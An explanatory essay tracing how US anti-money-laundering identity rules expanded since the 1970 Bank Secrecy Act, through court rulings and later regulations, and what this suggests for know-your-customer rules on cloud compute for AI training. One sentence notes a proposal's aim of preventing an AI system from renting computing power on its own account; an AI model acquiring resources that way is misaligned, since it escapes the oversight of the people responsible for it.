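# How anti-money-laundering identity rules expanded, and what that predicts for cloud compute customers

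## Bank identity rules, compute identity rules and the meaning of mission creep

Nearly every country has anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require private businesses to help the state detect and stop the disguising of criminal money. The core rule, know-your-customer (KYC), requires a business to establish who its customer is, and often why the customer wants the service, before or while serving them. US AML rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 to target tax evasion and drug money and has amended many times since. Governments now apply the same duties to terrorist finance, sanctions and fraud, and some have used them against protesters.

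Since 2021 the US government has tried to place comparable duties on companies that rent out computing power, first to catch hackers and later to track who trains large AI models. The newest such rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires export licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

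Supporters of identity rules for computing openly took the model from banking, and skeptics cite the same precedent, pointing to how far a law about drug money has expanded.

### What a bank must do

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Someone who sells drugs for cash cannot easily buy a house with $300,000 in small notes. So they deposit the money in portions, move it through a few companies or countries, and get it back as a loan or as false takings from a business such as a car wash. Most of these steps need a financial firm, which sees the transactions when the police do not. Lawmakers therefore require financial firms to identify customers, keep records and file reports. A firm with any of these duties is called a covered business.

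The business must first identify the customer, then keep records, monitor what the customer does, report anything suspicious and, in some cases, refuse the customer or freeze the money. In the United States the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that also runs the database that holds them. FinCEN and the banking regulators warn banks in joint guidance that an identification program alone will not satisfy their duties on suspicious activity or sanctions.

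Suppose a Brazilian engineer has moved to Texas and wants a checking account. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the bank to obtain four things before opening it: her name, date of birth, street address and an identification number. An American must give a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number, but she can give a passport number and the country that issued it. A clerk checks that the passport matches her, and software checks her name against the Treasury's sanctions lists. If she is actually on a list, the bank must turn her away or block her money. Otherwise, it opens the account and keeps her details until five years after the account closes.

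Most customers never see anything else happen. If a customer sells a car and deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR), which US businesses must file on cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

Now suppose she deposits $9,000 in cash on a Monday and another $9,000 on the Thursday. Neither deposit triggers a CTR, but the pattern may trip the bank's monitoring software, because splitting deposits to stay under the line is itself a crime, even where the money is clean. An employee looks at the account and perhaps calls her to ask where the cash came from. If the answer does not satisfy, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report on a customer or transaction that the business finds suspicious. Her case would be ordinary. According to Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial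 Crime in the 21st Century*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the commonest reasons for filing are doubt about where money came from and transactions just under the $10,000 line. (Anthony works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and is a firm critic of the system.)

A bank may ask a customer about the source of funds and may tell her that a restriction on her account relates to suspected fraud, but it may not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. Regulators restated this rule in a September 2026 joint statement, which Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarizes. The report does not legally accuse her of anything, and an investigator may read it within a week or never. The bank may also close her account if it decides she is too much trouble to keep, though the reporting duty does not require that.

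When a customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, because there may be a chain of other companies in between. FinCEN made this a general duty for banks in 2016, and until February 2026 it applied every time a company opened another account. According to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026), another law firm's summary, banks must now check when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

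### What it means to rent compute

"Compute" means processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processing, storage or networks from a provider instead of owning the machines. The chips stay in the provider's building and the customer logs in, possibly from another continent. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, gives Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services as examples in its statement *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*.

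Training a large AI model means running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that the compute developers put into training grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, much faster than hardware became cheaper. Few organizations can build a data center for that. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes in its introduction to the subject that some do, while many others rent.

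Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the most detailed early case for compute KYC, meaning know-your-customer duties on companies that supply large amounts of computing power. They pointed out that although the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent the chips, and no law required American cloud providers to check who was renting. Under their proposal, providers would verify every customer above a set amount of compute, keep records, report customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government, and cut off any customer the government names.

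One reason to put the duty on the provider is that it can end a rental in the middle of a job, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim argue that a threshold in total operations would therefore require little additional intrusion into customers' activity. In BlueDot Impact's example, a provider might report a developer who uses far more compute than its stated project could need, which is the computing equivalent of the engineer's two deposits.

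The Commerce Department had a different worry when it proposed in January 2024 that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers. In *Banking rules are coming to AI*, Nover quotes James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said that Russian cybercriminals and Chinese spies were using American cloud services for their operations. Lewis thought the measure would gain the US a few years before China found a way around it. CDT supported the goal but objected to the method, partly because to identify foreign users, a provider must first ask its American users to prove that they are American.

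Compute KYC thus had several purposes before it had any legal force. Egan and Heim alone list closing the export gap, giving early warning of sudden advances in AI capability, checking AI companies' voluntary promises, providing a basis for later safety law, and influencing other countries' standards. A footnote adds preventing an AI system from renting machines on its own account. These aims matter when measuring how much such rules have grown, because a scheme that starts with six aims can expand very far without exceeding its stated purpose.

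### Mission creep and five ways a rule can grow

Mission creep is the growth of a rule beyond its stated aim. The phrase covers too much to be useful whole, because a rule can stand still in one respect while it expands in another. It helps to separate five kinds of growth:

- Purposes. Congress wrote the BSA with tax evasion and drug money in view, and in 2001 it turned the same duties against terrorist finance.
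- Covered businesses. Duties that began at banks now also bind casinos, money transmitters and cryptocurrency exchanges.
- Data collected. A bank that once recorded a company's own details now also records the people behind the company.
- Users of the data. Reports that banks send to the Treasury are open to searches by the FBI and by state and local police.
- Consequences for the customer. In February 2022 Canadian banks froze protesters' accounts without a court order.

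This sorting was made for comparing banks with compute providers, and other divisions are possible. It helps to describe a proposal that FinCEN issued on 17 November 2026, two days before the new chip rule took effect. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes. Banks would permanently stop asking a company about its owners every time it opens another account. The proposal would explicitly confirm that banks may ask owners about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it. Banks could also no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number. The proposal would make data collection both less frequent and more searching, so it could fairly be described as either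 shrinking or expanding the rules.

Whether its purposes have also grown depends on how one words the original purpose. The proposal carries out an executive order of May 2026. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Calls for Stricter Vetting by Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the order's declared aim is to protect the financial system from illicit uses such as unpaid payroll taxes, money laundering, terrorist financing and labor trafficking. A defender can say that the BSA has covered tax evasion since 1970, so its purpose has not changed. Anthony describes targets that shifted from tax evasion to drugs, terror, fraud and finally immigration. Because both descriptions are accurate, there is reason to measure growth against what lawmakers said when they adopted a rule, rather than against an aim as broad as "illicit finance". By that test, the questions about work permits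 look like a new purpose for rules that began with tax and drug cases.

Growth of this sort need not be mission creep in the pejorative sense. A legislature may extend a law deliberately, after debate and for good reason. Congress did so in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the members' votes are on record. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports, by contrast, covers more transactions each year because of inflation, with no bill and no public comment. According to Anthony, it dates from a 1945 executive order, when the sum was worth around $180,000 in today's money, and nobody has adjusted it since. Congress could index the figure at any time, so leaving it alone is arguably a choice too, but no member has to defend it. Most regulation falls somewhere between these two cases, with an agency reading new duties into an old statute.

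This distinction is central to assigning blame but matters less for forecasting. A customer who hands over a passport today wants to know who will hold the copy in twenty years, and an open vote along the way does not change the answer. The distinction matters again for remedies, because an indexed threshold would stop drift but would not constrain a legislature that has changed its mind.

### Dates, 1970 to 2026

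| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1970 | Congress passes the Bank Secrecy Act |
| 1989 | The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes international AML standards |
| 2001 | The USA PATRIOT Act makes customer identification programs a duty for US banks |
| 2010 | Congress passes the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), under which foreign banks report on American customers |
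| 2016 | FinCEN requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of company customers |
| January 2021 | A presidential order tells the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of US cloud providers |
| February 2022 | Canada's government orders banks to freeze accounts linked to protest convoys |
| January 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes its cloud identity rule |
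| August 2026 | FinCEN permanently exempts US companies from reporting their owners to the government |
| 17 November 2026 | FinCEN proposes the changes on owners and immigration status |
| 19 November 2026 | The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect |

### A forecast from one precedent

Given how bank identity rules grew, how should we expect compute identity rules to develop, and how much can we infer from a single precedent?

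The growth of bank identity rules is, by itself, weak evidence that compute identity rules will grow too. It is only one case, and not a randomly chosen one. Bank rules come to mind as a precedent because they are large and famous, whereas nobody would think to cite an identity rule that had stayed small for fifty years. The table also shows a move away from expansion in August 2026.

The banking precedent is more useful when its parts are considered separately. A fixed dollar threshold catches more people as prices rise, and a fixed compute threshold would likewise catch more customers as chips improve and ordinary businesses come to use amounts of computing power that only a leading laboratory uses now. Compute rules should therefore expand in the same way unless they are designed not to, and Egan and Heim did ask for a threshold that the government reassesses periodically. Other parts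 of the precedent may not apply at all, because almost every adult in a rich country needs a bank account, while Egan and Heim's scheme would affect only customers who rent enough compute to train the most capable models.

The designers of compute KYC worked from the banking rules, so it is not an independent second case. The parts they copied are more likely to behave as they did in banking, which strengthens the precedent, but the designers could also see what had gone wrong there and leave it out. The banking record will have been a poor guide if, ten years from now, the thresholds have risen with the hardware, the records are still used only for export control, and no new agency has gained access to them.

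## The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the court rulings that upheld it

The Bank Secrecy Act is named for the foreign bank secrecy that its sponsors wanted to defeat. Congress believed that Americans were using banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade tax and hide other crimes. The bill gained a second purpose before it passed. Wright Patman, its author in the House, told colleagues that the Justice Department had also complained about record-keeping inside the United States. Some of the larger American banks had stopped photographing the checks drawn on them, and investigators wanted those copies, particularly for cases against organized crime. A House report also raised concerns about large cash deposits, which might come from a lottery racket or be meant for bribing an official. The opinions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the Supreme Court's 1974 ruling on the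 Act, recount this history and are available on FindLaw.

### What Congress left to the Treasury

The Act itself imposed very few requirements. It authorized the Treasury Secretary to require records and reports that would have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings", and nobody could break the law until the Secretary issued regulations.

The Secretary could decide which cash transactions banks must report, and at what size. He could extend record-keeping from banks to money transmitters, currency exchanges, credit card systems and any business that did something similar. He could also let other federal departments see the reports. So the Secretary could expand the data collected, the businesses covered and the users of the data by regulation, without another vote in Congress. The Act's stated purpose, to help criminal, tax and regulatory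 investigations, already covered most federal investigations.

The Treasury first used this discretion to narrow banks' duties. Its regulations of April 1972 required banks to copy nearly every check drawn on them. After consulting banks, trade associations and government agencies, a Treasury task force concluded that investigators could manage without copies of checks for $100 or less. The Treasury then exempted those checks, which made up about 90 percent of personal checks. Banks still had to record a taxpayer number for each new account, keep most records for five years and report cash transactions above $10,000. Travelers had to report carrying more than $5,000 across the border, and taxpayers had to disclose their foreign accounts.

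### *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974)

In June 1972 several bank customers, a national bank, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to stop the Act. They relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. They argued that a bank that copies a customer's checks on government orders acts as the government's agent and seizes the customer's records. A three-judge trial court rejected that argument but struck down the requirement to report domestic cash transactions, because the statute would have let the Secretary demand the details of practically any transaction, including personal checks.

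The Supreme Court upheld the whole scheme by six votes to three. The trial court had asked how far the Secretary could go under the statute, but Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, asked only how far the Secretary had gone. This narrower question made the government's case much easier. It also meant that anyone who objected to a later extension would have to bring a new case.

On record-keeping, Rehnquist reasoned that a bank is a party to the transactions it records, so the records were of its own business. They stayed at the bank, and the government would need existing legal process, such as a subpoena (a formal demand for documents), to see them. He concluded that keeping the records did not violate customers' Fourth Amendment rights. He gave little weight to the banks' complaint about cost. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on microfilming in 1971, while its annual net income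 exceeded $178 million.

Reports are harder to defend on this reasoning, because they go to the government without a subpoena. For reports on money crossing the border, Rehnquist relied on the government's broad power over foreign commerce. For reports on domestic cash, he told the banks that the rule required limited information about "abnormally large transactions in currency", much of which they already had.

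The Court did not rule on the customers' challenge to the domestic reports because they lacked standing to sue, which requires showing that the rule injures them. None had claimed to deal in more than $10,000 of cash. The ACLU feared that officials would use its bank records to identify its members, but the Court called that claim premature because nobody had yet demanded the records.

Justice Powell joined the majority but wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Blackmun also signed. Without their votes, Rehnquist would have had only four of nine. Powell accepted the $10,000 rule but warned that "a significant extension" of the reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions, though he didn't say how large an extension would be significant. He reasoned that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the Act let officials read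 the reports without asking a judge.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the law already went too far. He wrote that an agent who reads someone's checks learns who their doctors, lawyers, creditors and political allies are, what they read and where they worship. He argued that if usefulness to investigators were enough, the government could demand similar records from bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores. Justice Brennan objected mainly that Congress had delegated vague powers to the Secretary and backed them with criminal penalties.

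Justice Marshall criticized the majority for telling customers that they had sued too early while hinting that they would have no right to object once the bank had made its copies. He also doubted that legal process offered much protection. A Justice Department official had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the FBI saw bank records without legal process "with some degree of frequency".

### *United States v. Miller* (1976) and the third-party doctrine

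Marshall was right about the timing. In January 1973, firefighters at a burning warehouse rented by Mitch Miller in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to Miller's two banks, which gave them copies of his records without telling him. Prosecutors later used his checks to help prove a conspiracy that included renting a truck and buying sheet metal.

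Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. The US Attorney's office had filled in blank forms, which required the records to be produced on a day when the grand jury was not sitting. An appeals court agreed with him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 without deciding whether the subpoenas were valid.

Powell wrote in the opinion that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information in them. He reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass on what it knows, even if he assumed it would use the information only for banking. In Powell's view, the BSA's requirement that banks keep copies did not change this. The case became a foundation of the third-party doctrine, the US rule that a person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by a business they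 deal with. In a footnote, Powell distinguished the case from what he had warned about in 1974, saying that these subpoenas were narrow and that no official had conducted a wide-ranging inquiry without review.

In his dissent, Brennan quoted a California Supreme Court decision that had reached the opposite result under nearly identical words in the state constitution. The California judges had said that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so customers do not really choose to disclose their affairs. Powell did not directly answer this argument in his opinion.

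Together, the two rulings left customers poorly protected. In *Shultz*, the Court treated record-keeping as harmless partly because the government would need legal process to see the records. After *Miller*, a customer could not challenge that process when it was faulty. The bank could still object, but it had little reason to, and neither of Miller's banks did.

There is still a good case for the record-keeping rules. Investigators cannot subpoena a record the bank has thrown away, and by 1970 fewer banks were keeping permanent copies. Powell pointed out that courts had let tax officials summon bank records since 1925, so the Act preserved an existing power. The Treasury's regulations also stated that the Act gave officials no general right to inspect the files. In Miller's case, the system worked as its defenders describe, since the agents already had an informant's tip and knew about a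 burned distillery when they went to the banks.

This defense works for records that stay in a bank until an investigator has a reason to ask for them. It is much weaker for cash reports and the later suspicious activity reports, because the government receives those without a subpoena.

### What Congress gave back in 1978

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act bars federal authorities from obtaining a customer's bank records unless they use a permitted route, such as a subpoena, a search warrant or the customer's consent. With an ordinary subpoena, the government must normally notify the customer, who can then ask a court to block the subpoena. Consent can last up to three months, and banks may not require it as a condition of doing business, according to the text in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 95–630* (1978).

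The Act restored notice and a chance to object, but not a general warrant requirement. An agency using a subpoena needs only reason to believe that the records are relevant to a legitimate investigation.

The Act's exceptions remove much of the remaining protection. In the GovInfo text, the central ban opens with a list of the sections that override it. One exception exempts grand jury subpoenas from the notice rule, so a customer in Miller's position could still receive no notice. Others cover bank supervision, tax summonses (which follow their own procedures) and intelligence work, to which Congress added terrorism investigations in 2001. The Act also does not bind state or local police. A customer whose rights an agency violates can sue for damages but cannot use the Act to keep the evidence out of a trial.

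The most important exception for mission creep covers information that a federal statute or regulation requires a bank to report. When the Treasury creates a new reporting duty, the resulting reports automatically fall within this exception. The 1978 protection therefore shrinks as BSA reporting requirements grow, even if Congress doesn't amend the 1978 law.

### *Carpenter v. United States* (2018)

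The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in 2018, in a case about phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of these records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, using a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. Five Justices held that the police had needed a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a phone records its owner's movements almost everywhere without any deliberate act by the owner, and that people cannot do without a phone. Brennan had quoted a very similar point about the need for bank accounts in 1976. Even so, Roberts wrote that the ruling did not disturb *Miller*.

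In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from James Harper, a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The IRS had obtained his records along with those of thousands of other customers, and he wanted the Court to limit *Miller*. A cloud provider's account file, which holds a name, a payment method and a count of chip-hours, looks more like the deposit slips in *Miller* than the phone location records in *Carpenter*, so compute customers should probably expect courts to treat it like the deposit slips.

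### The $10,000 line

Rehnquist's phrase "abnormally large" depended on what $10,000 could buy. According to Anthony, it bought two new Corvettes in 1970, and today the engine alone would cost at least that much.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 38.8 in 1970 and 313.7 in 2024, so $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $81,000 in 2024 dollars. Inflation since then has pushed that figure somewhat higher. A $10,000 threshold in 2024 was equivalent to one of about $1,240 in 1970. If the Treasury had proposed a $1,240 threshold while *Shultz* was before the Court, Powell might well have called it a significant extension, and the customers would have found it much easier to show standing.

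Anthony writes that the 1970 Act codified the $10,000 figure, but Rehnquist's opinion places it in the Treasury's regulations, which means the Treasury can raise it without waiting for Congress. In 1952, the Treasury raised another cash threshold in an earlier rule, from $1,000 in bills of $50 or larger to $2,500 in bills of $100 or larger.

Congress and the Treasury have both recently considered raising the reporting threshold. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation, and the main banking trade groups support the bill, according to Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*. After inflation, $30,000 is worth a little over a third of the original 1970 threshold. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the Treasury was working on increases tied to how long a bank has known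 its customer. The threshold was still $10,000 that day, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, and the committee's chairman complained that a Treasury report on the thresholds was five years overdue.

In early 2025, however, the Treasury's FinCEN used a temporary order to lower the reporting threshold to $200 for businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters in certain areas along the Mexican border. One small business expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A federal court in Texas blocked the order while the case continued, finding that it "likely violates the Fourth Amendment", and a California court issued a similar injunction, according to Anthony.

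FinCEN then reissued the order with a $1,000 threshold. The March 2026 version covered parts of four states but exempted businesses protected by the injunctions, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*. The current version covers only listed areas of Texas and New Mexico and runs to 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*.

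The Treasury defends the orders as a way to follow drug cartels' cash, which is at least a reason specific to the area covered. But $1,000 is worth about $124 in 1970 money, which is not an abnormally large amount. Of these recent decisions, the Texas ruling comes closest to testing Powell's warning, but it is weak evidence of where the limit lies because it was preliminary and concerned a $200 threshold.

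FinCEN has also dropped one attempt to lower a threshold nationally. In 2020, it and the Federal Reserve proposed that financial firms collect information on cross-border transfers of $250 or more, down from $3,000. Cryptocurrency groups objected, and the agencies withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). FinCEN said the plan was more than five years old and the industry had changed, which leaves it free to propose a lower threshold again.

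## Customer identification after the USA PATRIOT Act

US regulators withdrew an earlier proposal after objections, as they later did with the $250 plan. In December 1998 the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions proposed a rule they called "Know Your Customer". They dropped it in March 1999, but most of its contents are now law.

### The proposal of 1998

In 1998, banks already had to report suspicious activity, but no rule specifically required them to look for it. The agencies proposed rules that would. One version, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1998), came from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. It would have required about 6,000 state banks to identify their customers, determine where their money came from, work out which transactions were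 normal for them, monitor their accounts for unusual transactions, and report any that looked suspicious. The FDIC thought this would be simple for a customer whose deposits were mostly wages, and harder for a rich customer with many sources of income.

The rule defined "customer" to include anyone for whom a bank maintained an account, such as the controlling shareholder of a private company. It also covered existing customers, though banks could profile most of them from records they already had. Examiners could require banks to produce the paperwork within 48 hours. The FDIC conceded that banks could invade customers' privacy by misusing the information. It said it expected banks to collect only the information the rule required and use it for nothing else, but it did not write those limits into the rule.

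The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favor, according to its withdrawal notice, also titled *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve reported over 17,000 comments on its own version. Most people who wrote to the FDIC were private citizens who called the plan an invasion of privacy. Banks also opposed it, saying it would cost too much, distract them from preparing their computers for the year 2000, and drive customers to financial firms outside the rule. They also called it redundant because they already knew their customers.

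### What Congress enacted in October 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Title III deals with money laundering, and section 326 requires the Treasury and the financial regulators to write rules for identifying customers. Commenters in 1999 had argued that the FDIC lacked the authority to impose its rule, and section 326 removed that objection.

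The agencies issued the rule for banks in 2003. A bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, as Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Allow Banks To Collect Customers' SSNs* explains. Under the regulation, which the eCFR publishes, the bank goes through these steps:

1. It collects the four identifiers that the Brazilian engineer had to give. A company gives its name, business address and taxpayer number.
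2. It verifies the customer's identity within a reasonable time. It can use documents, such as an unexpired passport, or other methods, such as comparing the details with a credit bureau's file. The second method suits accounts that customers open online.
3. If it cannot verify the customer, it follows its own written policy on when to refuse or close the account and when to file a suspicious activity report.
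4. It checks whether the customer is on any federal list of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose. The more familiar check against sanctions lists is a separate duty under other laws.
5. Besides the identifying details, it keeps a record of how it verified them, for five years after making that record. The record must describe any document the bank relied on, but the bank need not keep a copy.

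Section 311 lets the Treasury name a foreign country or bank as a "primary money laundering concern" and order US banks to take special measures, from keeping extra records to closing correspondent accounts. A foreign bank uses a correspondent account at a US bank to move dollars for its own customers. Section 312 requires US banks to investigate the foreign institutions that hold such accounts and to find out where foreigners with large private banking accounts got their money.

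Section 352 required many more businesses to have compliance programs, which consist of internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Congress had first listed those elements in 1992, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). By April 2026 FinCEN had program rules for eleven categories of business, including casinos, insurers, dealers in precious metals and credit card operators. Banks had complained in 1999 about losing customers to firms the rule didn't cover, and Congress in effect addressed that complaint by covering more of those firms.

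### The 2016 due diligence rule

FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule, which took effect in 2018, applies to banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms. When a company becomes a customer, the bank must identify one person who runs it and everyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, and record four identifiers for each, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). If five partners hold 20 percent each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company. The bank must verify the owners' identities, but it may take the company's word on who the owners are unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*.

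The rule also requires the bank to understand what the customer wants the account for, develop a risk profile and monitor transactions. In practice, the bank works out what transactions to expect in the account.

Banks were already expected to do much of this, and WilmerHale describes the rule as partly an effort to formalize existing expectations. Twelve years earlier, the 9/11 Commission staff report *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* had described similar duties. To recognize suspicious activity, according to the report, a bank had to know an account's beneficial owner, the customer's likely transactions and the general source of the money. Regulators could punish a bank whose systems were too weak to detect suspicious transactions. The duty to report those transactions therefore already required the profiling that the public had rejected in 1999, well before FinCEN wrote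 it into a rule.

### Which parts of the 1998 proposal came back

| 1998 proposal | Rules after 2001 |
| --- | --- |
| Identify new customers by methods the bank chooses | Returned in 2003, with four compulsory identifiers |
| Find the source of each customer's funds | No general rule. Section 312 requires it for large private accounts of foreigners, and banks ask others where they see a risk |
| Work out normal and expected transactions | Returned in 2016 as part of the risk profile |
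| Monitor accounts for unusual transactions | Returned in 2016, though the reporting duty already implied it |
| Report suspicious transactions | Already law in 1998 |
| Treat beneficial owners as customers | Returned in 2016 in narrower form, for companies and from a 25 percent stake |
| Give examiners records within 48 hours | Returned in 2001 with a limit of 120 hours, in section 319 |

The list check was new in 2001. The 1998 proposal had also set no retention period.

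One theory of mission creep is that officials hold on to rejected proposals until a crisis weakens the opposition. The timing of the customer identification requirement fits this theory, because Congress made identification compulsory 31 months after the regulators dropped their proposal. The timing of section 311 fits too, because a House committee had approved similar powers in 2000 in a bill that never became law.

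The theory explains the rest of the table less well. The duty to profile customers became an explicit general rule only in 2016. FinCEN started work on that rule in 2012, with no comparable emergency. It published the final version a month after the Panama Papers, a leak of a law firm's files on hidden company owners, so the scandal may have helped at the end. A general duty to find the source of funds has never returned.

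The crisis therefore explains how quickly the 2001 law passed better than it explains the whole expansion of identity rules. The 1998 proposal would have taken effect in April 2000, so the protest delayed mandatory identification by about three years and the written profiling duty by about eighteen years.

### Would identification have stopped the hijackers?

Defenders of the 2001 law reply that the September 11 attacks exposed a real weakness, regardless of what regulators had proposed before. Their argument is strong on finding suspects but weak on stopping them from opening accounts.

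The 9/11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and about $300,000 of that passed through the hijackers' US bank accounts, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. About $130,000 arrived by wire, mostly from a man named Ali in Dubai. The hijackers also brought cash and traveler's checks into the country and drew on foreign accounts. They opened their US accounts in their own names, using passports and other identification.

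The 9/11 Commission's staff found no evidence that any hijacker had used a false Social Security number to open an account. In some cases, a bank employee had filled the empty Social Security number field with a date of birth or visa number to complete the form. In an early article carried by Police1, by contrast, an FBI official named Lormel said that banks had learned from the attacks to check for falsified applications.

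A clerk following the 2003 rule would probably still have opened the hijackers' accounts, because the rule allows a foreigner to give a passport number. Closer monitoring would not have helped either, because the hijackers made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do. No bank filed a suspicious activity report on them before the attacks, and the staff concluded that, even in hindsight, none should have.

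The weakness was that the government could not find accounts quickly. It had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al Qaeda operatives in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until September 10. On August 27, al Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets for the flight he helped hijack. The 9/11 Commission staff wrote that the FBI could have found the two men if it had learned of the accounts in August, but no agent could realistically have asked thousands of banks one at a time.

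Section 314(a) of the Act, which lets the government query those banks together, addressed this problem much more directly than section 326. Identification does make such a search more accurate, because a date of birth or passport number helps distinguish people who share a name. An official at one large financial institution told the staff that New York City alone had 85 people named Mohamed Atta, the name of the plot's leader.

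Some evidence also suggests that identification deters. Ali sent his first $5,000 through a Dubai exchange house that copied his work ID. He sent the next $114,500 through another that required no identification, mostly using aliases. This is only one man's choice, and the 9/11 Commission staff thought he relied less on aliases to avoid notice than on the volume of ordinary transfers leaving Dubai. Section 326 would not have applied to either business. Section 312 is more relevant because most of the later money passed through the second exchange house's correspondent account at Citibank, and Citibank would now have to ask what kind of business the exchange house was.

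### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have made identification more convenient for banks. Since the summer of 2025, a bank may get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of asking the customer, according to Goodwin's *Agencies Permit Banks And Credit Unions To Obtain Customer TINs* (2025). Customers had become reluctant to give out the number because of data breaches and identity theft. They now disclose less themselves, but the bank still gets the number.

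The February 2026 order that ended repeat checks on company owners also lets a company confirm orally that its old details are still correct (National Law Review, *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners*, 2026). The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the order and said US banks open 140 to 160 million accounts a year (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements*, 2026). That figure appears to include personal accounts, which never needed an ownership check, so it probably overstates the savings.

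Regulators have delayed rules for some businesses and proposed them for others. In July 2025 the US Treasury announced that it would postpone the anti-money-laundering program rule for investment advisers to January 2028 and revisit a plan to make them identify customers. In June 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed customer identification programs for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

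A separate proposal from April 2026 would require financial institutions to review the government's published AML priorities and, where appropriate, include them in their risk assessments, according to a FinCEN fact sheet (2026). If the rule becomes final, the Treasury could more easily change what compliance programs target by revising the list of priorities.

The November 2026 proposal on company owners is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent defends it as a way to cut unnecessary work and give banks more flexibility against criminal organizations and cartels. FinCEN does not define the "risk indicators" or "supervisory concerns" that would justify asking about an owner's immigration status. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes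 Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) warns that banks that ask could face discrimination claims.

In June 2026, FinCEN advised banks that a customer's use of an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number might justify a closer look, although having one does not establish anyone's immigration status, according to Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification*.

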